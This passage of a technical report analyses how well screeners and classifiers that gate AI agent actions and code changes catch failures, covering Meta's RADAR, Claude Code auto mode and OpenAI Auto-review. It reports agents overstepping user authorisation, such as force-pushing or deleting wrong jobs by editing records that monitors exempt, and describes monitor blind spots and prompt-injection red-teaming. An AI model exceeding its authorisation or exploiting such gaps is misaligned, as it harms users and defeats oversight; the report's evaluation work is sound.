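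The mistake is worse when two screeners run side by side and either can send an action to review. If each has a recall of 90% and they miss the same failures, 10% of failures escape both, rather than the 1% calculated by multiplying their miss rates. Two classifiers trained on the same past failures are likely to miss many of the same ones.

The recalls of successive stages multiply when the company measures each stage only on the failures that the earlier stages kept, as in Grossman and Cormack's example with a final recall of 42%. However, two certificates of 98% recall for separate stages, each at 95% confidence, together guarantee only 96% recall at 90% confidence. It is simpler to certify the whole system with one sample and count a failure as caught only if it reaches review.

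Repeated checks also add false positives. Gao calculates that a harmless task that goes through ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, has a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm. If the checks aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. A company that screens every step of a session should therefore measure how many whole sessions it flags.

### A cascade with a recall target

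*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-stage system of this kind, built to save compute. An AI agent often keeps working on a task long after it has gone wrong. The system tries to detect this early and abort the attempt, without aborting too many attempts that would have succeeded.

Ruan and colleagues want to avoid aborting successful attempts, so their recall is the share of those attempts that survive every check. A triage screener must instead keep failures from passing unreviewed, but the same mathematics applies with failures and successes swapped.

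After each of the agent's first six rounds of interaction, a *probe* (a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations) estimates the chance of failure. If the estimate is above that round's threshold, the system aborts the attempt. Ruan and colleagues choose the six thresholds as follows:

1. They train the probes so that each attempt gets its score from a probe that had no training data from the same task.
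2. They divide the tasks into 20% for calibration, 20% for comparing designs and 60% for testing.
3. They give each round a recall target between 85% and 100%. With six options for each of six rounds, there are 46,656 designs.
4. For each design, they set every round's threshold with the Clopper-Pearson bound on the calibration tasks.
5. They run each design on the comparison tasks and keep those whose overall recall exceeds the target by at least two percentage points. Of these, they choose the one that saves the most computation.
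6. If they need a formal guarantee, they freeze the chosen design and calculate one Clopper-Pearson bound from new data. If the bound is below the target, the system aborts nothing.

They tested the system on a crafting game and a simulated online shop with three small language models, making 800 attempts for each of the six combinations of model and environment. The table gives the range of reductions in generated text across these combinations.

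| Recall target | Same target for every round | Best single check | Cascade |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0–8% | 3–40% | 25–60% |
| 95% | 0% | 1–26% | 14–45% |
| 97% | 0% | 0–16% | 7–32% |

The cascade did best in every case because it could apply its strictest checks in the rounds where the probes were most informative. For one model in the online shop, the probe was barely better than chance after the first round and very good after the third. A system that uses the same target in every round wastes part of its allowance for lost successes on rounds like the first.

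These savings come from step 5, without the formal certificate. Average recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings, but individual runs varied more. For one model on the crafting game, Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 random splits of the tasks. Up to 12 of the 20 runs fell below the target without the two-point margin, compared with at most four when it was used. An operator relying on a single run should therefore also run step 6, which requires at least 59 successful attempts for a target of 95% and far more to pass reliably.

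They also compared the Clopper-Pearson rule with the conformal quantile, using one check after the first round and a recall target of 95%. The conformal version saved more computation, but its average recall was 93.3%, 95.4% and 94.0% for the three models. The Clopper-Pearson version achieved 96.6% to 97.7%. A conformal threshold should reach its target on average. It may have fallen short for two of the models because attempts at the same task resemble each other, which leaves fewer independent examples than attempts.

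### What document review learned about certified stopping

Lawyers searching a large collection read documents in batches that software picks as most likely to be relevant, until they decide to stop. The stopping point serves the same purpose as a threshold. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder examined the stopping rules that claimed a statistical guarantee and found that only one actually had one.

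The most common rule uses a random sample of labelled documents. After each batch, the lawyers check what share of the relevant sample documents they have found, and they stop once it reaches the goal. This is the empirical quantile again, with the same bias. Lewis and colleagues give an example in which every document is relevant and the goal is a recall of 50%. With a sample of ten, the lawyers stop when they find the fifth sample document, and their average recall is about 45%.

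Other lawyers stop when the software seems to have found all the relevant documents, and then sample the remaining ones. If the sample contains a relevant document, they add it to the training data, continue the search and later draw another sample. Each new sample gives an incomplete search another chance to pass by luck. A company makes the same mistake if it retrains a slightly inadequate screener every week and tests it on fresh failures until it passes. If each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the company has about a 40% chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts.

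The *countdown* rule estimates the total number of relevant documents from a sample and stops the search once the lawyers have found that many. It ignores sampling error, so the estimated recall can exceed 100%. Suppose a month of random reviews in the running example finds 25 failures instead of the expected 30. The company would estimate 83 failures a day, but reviewers find 95 among the flagged actions, so the estimated recall would be 114%.

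Cormack and Grossman's *Target* rule was the valid exception. The lawyers draw random documents until they have ten relevant ones, then search until they have found all ten again. Cormack and Grossman claimed 70% recall at 95% confidence, but Lewis and colleagues calculate that the rule guarantees 74% at the same confidence. One wrong label can make the search much longer, because the software may rank a mislabelled document near the bottom. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) extends the rule to other recall goals and confidence levels.

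Lewis and colleagues propose a more flexible rule, which they call the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound. With *n* relevant documents in the sample and a recall goal *r*, the lawyers stop when they have found *j* of them, where *j* is the smallest number for which

P(Bin(*n*, *r*) ≤ *j* − 1) ≥ 95%.

For 100 documents and a goal of 95%, the lawyers must find *j* = 99, the same number as with the Clopper-Pearson threshold. For a goal of 80%, they must find 14 of 14 documents, 92 of 106, or 380 of 457. They fix *j* before the search starts, so checking after every batch does no harm.

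The smallest valid sample usually didn't give the lowest total cost, because it required lawyers to find all 14 relevant documents in the sample. Doing so usually took them far beyond a recall of 80%, and the last relevant documents take the most reading to find. In one of nine test searches, the highest cost over 100 trials was 14 times as great with a sample of 14 relevant documents as with a sample of 30. The smallest sample did give the lowest cost for a topic with a prevalence of 0.24%. There, each relevant document in the sample took about 410 reviews to find, and the software soon found all the relevant documents even with the smallest sample.

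Failures are even rarer in the running example, where finding each one takes 1,000 reviews. But the company pays for the calibration sample only once, while a threshold that is too low adds review costs every day. With 59 calibration failures and no misses allowed, the threshold has an average recall of 98.3%. With 208 failures and five misses allowed, the average is 97.1%, which is closer to the 95% the company asked for, so fewer actions go to review. The larger sample is worth collecting if the company expects to keep the screener for a long time.

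*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) objects that confidence-based rules do not account for the cost of reaching the recall target. It proposes stopping when further reading is no longer worth its cost for the decision the documents inform. That is a reasonable way to choose a target, but a company that promises customers a minimum recall still needs a bound to show it has kept that promise.

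## What deployed systems catch: code changes at Meta and agent actions in Claude Code

Operators of deployed screeners rarely publish a recall guarantee. They publish failure rates or miss rates instead. Whether such a rate supports a recall claim depends on which outputs it covers, who labelled them and what share of all outputs went to review. Meta and Anthropic have published enough detail to check this. Meta scores code changes and lets some of the safest through without a human reviewer. Anthropic uses a classifier to decide which actions its coding agent, Claude Code, may take without asking the user.

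### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta's Diff Risk Score model estimates how likely a code change (a *diff*) is to cause a production incident, such as an outage. Adams and colleagues write that Meta optimises it for high recall at a given selection rate. In their example, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, six times as many as random selection would. In the running example, a screener with the same rates would send 10,000 actions to review, twice the company's capacity, and miss 40 of the 100 failures.

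The figure gives recall and selection rate together, as a recall claim should. But Adams and colleagues don't say which changes it comes from or how many incidents they included. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) give those details for earlier versions in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. They tested the models on 181,052 changes from the summer of 2023, along with 305 incidents, and trained them only on older changes. The table compares the regression model Meta was using at the time with the best language model they tried.

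| Changes flagged | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by language model | Second organisation: regression | Second organisation: language model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 88.8% |

The last two columns come from 160 incidents in another part of Meta, whose changes the language model had not trained on. The model did nearly as well there, so its advantage over the regression probably wasn't specific to one team's code.

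Meta could calculate these real recall figures without audits because severe incidents are hard to overlook. Experts review each incident and identify what triggered it, so they find harmful changes whether or not the model flagged them. The labels are incomplete because Meta blocks high-scoring changes during sensitive periods. If an author reworked a blocked change, nobody learned whether the original would have caused an incident.

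The sample of 305 incidents is large enough to give a useful lower bound on recall. The language model caught 129 of them at a selection rate of 10%, so the bound is about 38% at 95% confidence. If the newer figure of 60% came from a sample of the same size, its lower bound would be about 55%. Meta reports on its engineering blog that the score let developers land more than 10,000 changes with "minimal production impact" during a major partner event in 2024, when they would previously have had to wait. The post gives no recall figure.

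A similar model at Amazon appears to do much better. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,980 code changes from Prime Video, of which 149 had caused incidents. Its random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, had a recall of 83% and a precision of 81%, so it flagged only about 5% of the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the same changes and a few labelled examples. It caught 78% of the changes that had caused incidents but flagged about a quarter of all changes.

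The comparison with Meta is less favourable than it looks. Kurup and colleagues used cross-validation instead of testing on later changes, and they took the harmful changes from the 40 software packages with the most incidents. The 149 changes also came from only 100 code reviews, so closely related changes may have been in both the training and test data. Kurup and colleagues intend the model to flag changes for human review, but they don't report results from live use.

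### How a change gets through RADAR

Meta also uses the score inside RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a funnel that decides which changes can *land*, or join the shared code, without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues describe these stages:

1. RADAR sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Programs that apply a fixed, pre-approved edit throughout the code skip the later risk checks. Changes by AI agents and people don't.
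2. It checks the source. Many AI changes come from *runbooks*, which are preset prompts for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and engineers rarely reverted or rejected them. Each runbook also has a daily limit. For human authors, RADAR checks role and experience.
3. Fixed rules exclude some changes, for example to open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting rules.
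4. The Diff Risk Score has to be low enough. For trusted runbooks, the safest 50% of changes qualify. For other AI sources it is the safest 20%, and for people the safest 5% by default.
5. A language model reads the change. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk disqualifies the change.
6. An AI-written change that passes lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. The author of a human-written change can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review too.

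A change that fails any stage goes to a person, so the whole funnel acts as the screener. For changes that go through every stage, the funnel's recall is at least as high as that of its best stage. Some changes skip stages because each organisation within Meta sets its own thresholds. One organisation has relaxed the risk threshold for AI changes so far that it effectively relies on the language model alone.

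### Why a low incident rate is not recall

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

Recall would be the share of all incident-causing changes that RADAR sent to a person. To calculate it from a ratio of failure rates, one also needs the selection rate, *s*. If *ρ* is the failure rate among passed outputs divided by the rate among reviewed ones, then

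recall = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *ρ*).

A ratio of one fiftieth can mean very different things:

| Share of outputs sent to review | Recall if *ρ* is 1/50 |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 84.7% |
| 4% | 67.6% |

Adams and colleagues don't report what share of Meta's changes still go to a human reviewer, so we can't tell which row applies. If RADAR passed only a tenth of all changes, a recall of 99.8% would be unremarkable, since reviewing a random 90% would already catch 90% of failures. At the running example's selection rate of 4%, a ratio of 1/50 would give poor recall. That example's screener has a recall of 95% because its ratio is about 1/456.

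Adams and colleagues also calculate the published ratio over the wrong group, because they include all the changes RADAR reviewed, about 200,000 of which it didn't land. If all the incidents came from the changes it did land, those changes would have about 1/31 of the incident rate elsewhere and could have about half the revert rate.

The eligible changes were safer to begin with, so a low incident rate also doesn't show that the funnel identifies risky changes well. Meta could have reported a very low incident rate by landing only formatting changes, without scoring anything. The residual failure rate has the same weakness when failures are rare. In the 2024 tests, the half of changes with the lowest risk scores caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the other half. RADAR's lower ratio could reflect a better model, its other stages or safer kinds of change, and the published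 figures aren't detailed enough to separate these effects.

Human review further complicates the comparison because reviewers stop some bad changes before they land, so the incident rate for other changes leaves out those failures. Experts also examined the incidents from RADAR-reviewed changes and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them, but they made that judgement in hindsight.

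Meta also doubled the share of changes that could qualify on risk score, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues write that this did not degrade safety, but they report only one revert rate and one incident rate for the whole period. Even a clear rise in incidents after Meta raised the limit might not show in the combined rate.

They acknowledge most of these problems. They note that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random, that the mix of eligible changes shifted during the rollout, and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time as the threshold. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident. When several changes land close together, it can be hard to tell which caused an incident.

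Meta could measure RADAR's recall with data it probably already has. It could run the current funnel on the changes that caused past incidents, using only information available before each change landed, and count how many the funnel would have sent to a person. Abreu and colleagues did this for the risk score alone. Meta would need blind audits of the changes that RADAR approves to learn about faults that don't cause incidents.

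### How auto mode screens an agent's actions

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or edited a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company worried that users had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier decides in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

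Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows file reads and searches, and any action that matches a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a particular test command. It also allows edits to files in the project directory, because users can inspect and undo them with version control. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists some exceptions to this, such as the agent's own configuration files. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests.

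The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same input again in the second stage and is asked to reason before deciding. The first stage therefore works as a screener and the second as an automated review.

Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This keeps the agent's explanations from misleading the classifier, and it keeps hostile text in a web page or file from reaching it. But the classifier often can't check facts. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent picks job abc123 from a list, the classifier's input doesn't show whose job that is.

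When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told and looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false positive usually leads to one retry.

### What 52 real cases can show

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026. The first set was 10,000 real calls from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second was 52 *overeager* actions, also from real sessions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third was 1,000 attempts to leak data, which Anthropic generated.

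| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 20, but it raised the miss rate on the real cases from 6.6% to 17%. At these rates, the first stage would flag about 93 of the 100 failures in the running example and about 8,500 harmless actions, more than the company could review. After the second stage, 83 failures and 400 harmless actions would still be flagged. The second stage would catch about 89% of the failures it received, for an end-to-end recall of 83%.

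Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is the most relevant of the three miss rates because it comes from real mistakes, but 52 cases are too few for a strong claim. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, certifying 95% recall takes at least 59 failures with no misses, so even catching all 52 would certify only 94.4%. A 17% miss rate means nine misses, which puts the lower bound on recall at about 72%. The first-stage figure is harder to interpret because 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number of cases. It may be an average over several runs.

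Even the bound of 72% would be too optimistic. Anthropic used the 52 cases to tune the first stage and to decide what information the classifier should see, so they are no longer fresh test data. They also came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be worse at catching those.

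The synthetic result is much more precise, with a lower bound on recall of about 93%, but it covers only leaks that Anthropic generated.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every new version did more harm than good.

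### How many dangerous commands people catch

A 17% miss rate could still be an improvement if people miss more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users now approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many are clicking without reading. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

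An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Anthropic then ran the classifier on the same commands. It published the overlap between the two, from which the full table follows:

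| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers also got worse as they worked. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

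Adding the testers to the classifier, so that either could stop a command, would have raised recall only slightly, to 89.6%. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught only six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

The gap is too large to dismiss easily, although the setting may exaggerate it. The testers were not working on their own code, and a bad command would not have hurt them. A dedicated reviewer who sees one failure in every 42 flagged actions, as in the running example, should also be more alert than someone interrupted dozens of times while programming. If the reviewers in that example did as badly as the testers, they would stop only 13 of the 95 failures the screener sent them. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents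 for approval, which suggests that people look more carefully when the question is less routine.

The classifier's 89% is harder to generalise because it was measured on planted commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The post doesn't give the number of different commands. If the study reused a few commands across its 1,053 prompts, those prompts provide much less evidence than their number suggests. The post also gives no new false positive rate, so readers can't tell whether the classifier had become stricter since March.

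### Red-teaming and real sessions

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% when Apollo tested it again. Anthropic doesn't say who paid for the work.

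The 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had seen while making its improvements. Apollo kept a separate set of attacks hidden. On that set, the new classifier caught about half of the previously missed attacks and missed about 2% of the previously caught ones. If the hidden attacks also started with a 12% miss rate, these figures imply about 8% afterwards, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

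In a separate test, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections, hidden instructions meant to take control of an agent, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against Claude without auto mode was only 0.09%, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. The result is therefore better evidence of the models' resistance to injection than of the classifier's recall.

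The evidence from real use has the same weakness as RADAR's incident rate. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The post doesn't give the total number of sessions in each mode, so the rates across all sessions are unknown. Users also chose their own mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison favours auto mode but doesn't show what share of harmful actions it stops.

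### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, report the highest published miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The user's goal was clear in each request, but the exact target or scope often was not, as in "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to touch for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then carried out the tasks in auto mode, and the team examined all 253 actions that tried to change something.

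| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier saw the action | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| Exempt file edits | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |

Part of the 81% comes from the exemption for file edits. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project directory. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the record directly, and auto mode allowed the edit. Anthropic's test gave the classifier a set of cases to judge, so the resulting miss rate doesn't measure how often harmful actions avoid the classifier through an exemption.

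But the exemption explains only a small part of the gap between 17% and 81%, because the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their workload, in which requests place permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, such as two jobs with almost identical names. They don't regard their figure as contradicting Anthropic's. Misses were most common when the request named a single target, at 94%, compared with 78% for the broadest requests. A command that deletes one wrong item looks routine, so it raises less suspicion than one that deletes many. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of that trend.

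The classifier also lacked the information it needed. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reused three of the four kinds of task with other models, including a reviewer that was given only the user's words and the proposed command. After they clarified the terms in the requests, the agent still chose a wrong target in 40–49% of the runs in which it changed anything, under every form of oversight they used. None of their reviewers had access to the environment, so none could check whether the agent had chosen the items the user meant.

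The different workload is only a partial defence of auto mode. Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block include an agent guessing which job a user wants to cancel or deleting branches after a vague request to clean them up. The stress test contained close versions of both, and auto mode missed 53% of the unsafe actions in the job tasks and 77% in the branch tasks. The classifier evaluated all the branch deletions.

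The exact percentages deserve less weight because the test used one agent model, ran each request once, and relied on a language model to label the actions. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would have lowered the miss rate only to 79.6%. The results also describe auto mode in April 2026. Anthropic's documentation now lists rules against deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, and against commands that reach other users' jobs. These rules may have reduced the 70% figure, but most edits inside the project directory are still exempt.

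### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI has a similar system for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a *sandbox*, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. For actions outside those limits, a separate model decides whether to allow them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a typical breakdown from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which rejected seven. The sandbox boundary therefore serves as the screener, selecting 7.2% of actions for review without any training.

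In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewing model rejected 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. The second figure covers three types of attack and, according to a footnote, falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the model allowed most of those extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the cases weren't failures, and OpenAI should have settled which ones before running the test. On another benchmark, the model caught 96.1% of harmful sessions, but a session counted as caught if the model would have rejected at least one action in it.

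These figures all measure the reviewing model's detection rate on the cases it was given. They exclude harmful actions inside the sandbox, which the model never reviews. If a fifth of all failures happened there, a detection rate of 90.3% would give an end-to-end recall of 72%. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that red-teaming found ways to mislead the model into approving commands.

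Trajectory Labs also tested Codex in the study that Anthropic commissioned. The prompt injections succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 69%, compared with 99.3% in OpenAI's own test. Anthropic had an interest in the result, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the study. The two tests also used different attacks. Those in the Trajectory Labs test were optimised to succeed against an older Claude model, and many required the agent to use a web browser.

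## When outputs drift

At a fixed threshold, drift can change a screener's recall only by changing the failures' scores, and many kinds of drift don't affect those scores.

### Which changes lower recall

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In *covariate drift*, the features of the outputs change, but an output with given features is as likely to be a failure as before. In *label shift*, the prevalence of failures changes. In *real concept drift*, outputs with the same features become more or less likely to be failures. For example, if the company stops letting its agents issue refunds above $50, refunds above that amount that used to be harmless become failures. A screener trained under the old rule will probably still give them low scores.

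If failures become more or less common but their scores keep the same distribution, the number of misses changes but recall doesn't. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for attacks on AI agents' tool calls. The frequency of attacks affects the share of all fields that are both corrupted and let through, but not the share of attacked fields that get past a filter.

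Drift in the harmless actions doesn't change recall either, as long as the threshold stays fixed. But if a new tool doubles the false positive rate, the screener flags about 7,900 actions a day instead of 4,000. The company then has to raise the threshold to fit its review capacity, which lowers recall, and the old certificate no longer applies.

A change in the mix of failures does affect recall. Suppose the screener has a recall of 98% on misused passwords and 60% on wrong refunds:

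| | Misused passwords | Wrong refunds | Failures caught | Misses | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original mix | 95 | 5 | 96.1 | 3.9 | 96.1% |
| New mix, same total | 60 | 40 | 82.8 | 17.2 | 82.8% |
| New mix, more refunds | 95 | 63 | 130.9 | 27.1 | 82.8% |

Recall falls from 96.1% to 82.8% even though the screener still catches the same share of each type of failure. In the last row, reviewers find a third more failures than before, so they could easily conclude that the screener has improved.

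A new model, tool or task can also change the scores within a type. Suppose the screener has learned that agents usually search for password files before misusing a password. If a new model finds the password in a single step, its failures lack that clue and get lower scores.

### How far recall can fall

Let *P* be the distribution of the old failures and *Q* that of the new ones. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs *A*:

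TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

The outputs that the screener flags at a fixed threshold are one such set, *F*. The old recall is *P*(*F*) and the new recall is *Q*(*F*), so

new recall ≥ old recall − TV(*P*, *Q*).

In the mix example, the distance is 0.35 because 35% of the failures moved from one type to the other. The bound guarantees a recall of only 61.1%, well below the actual 82.8%. Recall would fall by the full 35 points only if the screener had caught every failure that disappeared and missed every one that replaced it. Ordinary drift is unlikely to cause this, but an attacker might cause it deliberately.

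Rahman and colleagues use the same bound for the rate at which corrupted fields get through. When they gradually added noise to their detector and kept the thresholds fixed, this rate exceeded the 2% limit only at a distance of about 0.41. The bound at that distance was 43%.

The company can tighten the bound by comparing only the scores of old and new failures, since the screener uses nothing else. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that going from data to scores can't increase the distance between two distributions, and *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that a bound based on the raw data can be much looser. Because a threshold only splits the scores into high and low, the company needs only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. According to *On a Probability Inequality for Order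 Statistics* (2026), the KS distance is often much smaller than the total variation distance.

The total variation distance is hard to estimate because *Q* includes new failures that nobody has found. Even with a sample of them, estimating it is impractical without knowing the two densities, according to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025). Detailed records of two sets of actions will have no exact matches, so a naive estimate of the distance would be 1 even if nothing had changed.

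The KS distance between scores is easier to estimate, but a standard bound still requires about 740 new labelled failures to estimate it within five percentage points at 95% confidence, even if the company knows the old distribution exactly. The company could instead measure the new recall directly, which takes far fewer labelled failures.

### What each response needs

The responses to drift differ mainly in what the company has to know about the new outputs:

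| Response | Needed from new outputs | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Labels | The labels include failures that the old screener missed |
| A threshold for each group | The group of each output | Failures within each group keep their scores |
| Weighted conformal methods | Features | The drift is covariate, and the old failures resemble the new ones |
| Adaptive conformal inference | A label after every step | An average over a long period is good enough |
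| Alarm on the score distribution | Scores | The drift affects many outputs |

### Retraining

Facebook retrains its test-selection model every week. Companies that rely on human reviewers often have to wait longer for labels. Sadeghian and colleagues separate calculations that need only features, which can run immediately, from those that need labels, which can use only data old enough to have them. If reviews take three days, a screener retrained today won't have been trained on any labeled examples from a tool introduced yesterday.

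Retraining can also do harm. If a logging fault garbles the features, the error rate rises just as it would under real drift, and a model retrained on the faulty data will learn the fault. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore built a system that first tries each retrained model on part of the traffic and restores the old model if the new one does worse.

They compared it with six other policies on 13 data streams, and no policy was best throughout. Policies that retrained often did best when the cost of retraining was low. At higher costs, the new system beat detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and no response on four streams, each within a limited range of costs. When each retraining cost as much as one prediction error, removing the trial stage improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. They scored policies by correct predictions minus costs, a form of accuracy, so the ranking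 may not hold for a screener that looks for rare failures.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) tests a policy that intervenes on a loan-risk model only when it detects enough drift. On 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018, the policy cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year, and made the model only modestly worse at ranking loans by risk. It chose between retraining and a cheaper recalibration partly by checking the year's predictions against known loan outcomes. The company in the running example reviews only 5% of its actions, so it would have much weaker evidence for such a choice.

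A retrained screener also needs a new certificate. Reusing the old certification failures would measure its recall on the old mix of failures, and that mix may have changed.

### Thresholds for each group

If recall is 95% in every group of outputs, it is 95% for any mix of those groups. The company can group actions by tool or task, but not by type of failure, because it doesn't know in advance which are failures.

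Rahman and colleagues tested a version of this on tool calls, whose fields include the account and amount of a payment. Hidden text in an email or web page can cause an agent to fill in a field wrongly. The team set a separate threshold for each kind of field, based on a score for how strongly untrusted text had influenced the value. A single limit for all fields can hide failures in a rare kind. Fields that specify where an action goes, such as a recipient or account, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the average violation rate could allow violations in about 8% of these fields.

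They used recorded runs of six language models on two benchmarks. They set the thresholds, then applied them unchanged under eight new conditions with different models or attacks, using a 2% limit and 20 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for each kind of field stayed within the limit every time, while two versions of a single threshold did so in 57.5% and 65.6% of cases. They also set thresholds on three sets of tools and applied them to a fourth, in 24 combinations of model and tool set. Separate conformal thresholds met the limit in all 24 combinations, and a single conformal threshold met it in 12.

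Some of this robustness probably comes from the strictness of the separate thresholds. They let through no violations under the eight new conditions, so they could have performed somewhat worse and still stayed below 2%. They also interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields. When the system rejected every flagged call, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, down from 35.1% without a defence.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires calibration data from every group. Rahman and colleagues never had more than 22 password and credential fields to calibrate on, too few for a 1% limit, so they had to pool them with other high-risk fields. In the running example, collecting the 59 failures needed to certify 95% recall for a group with 5% of the failures would take more than three years at 1,000 random reviews a day.

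*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers cases where the groups aren't known. Its method sets a threshold for each new output by giving more weight to the calibration failures that resemble it. The team tested the method on false answers from the language model LLaMA-3-8B, with a recall target and calibration on false answers only. The model answered trivia questions and school mathematics problems, in a mix that varied across 100 test sets. With a single ordinary threshold, average recall was close to the target, but recall varied widely between test sets. The new method reduced this variation without using labels from the test sets.

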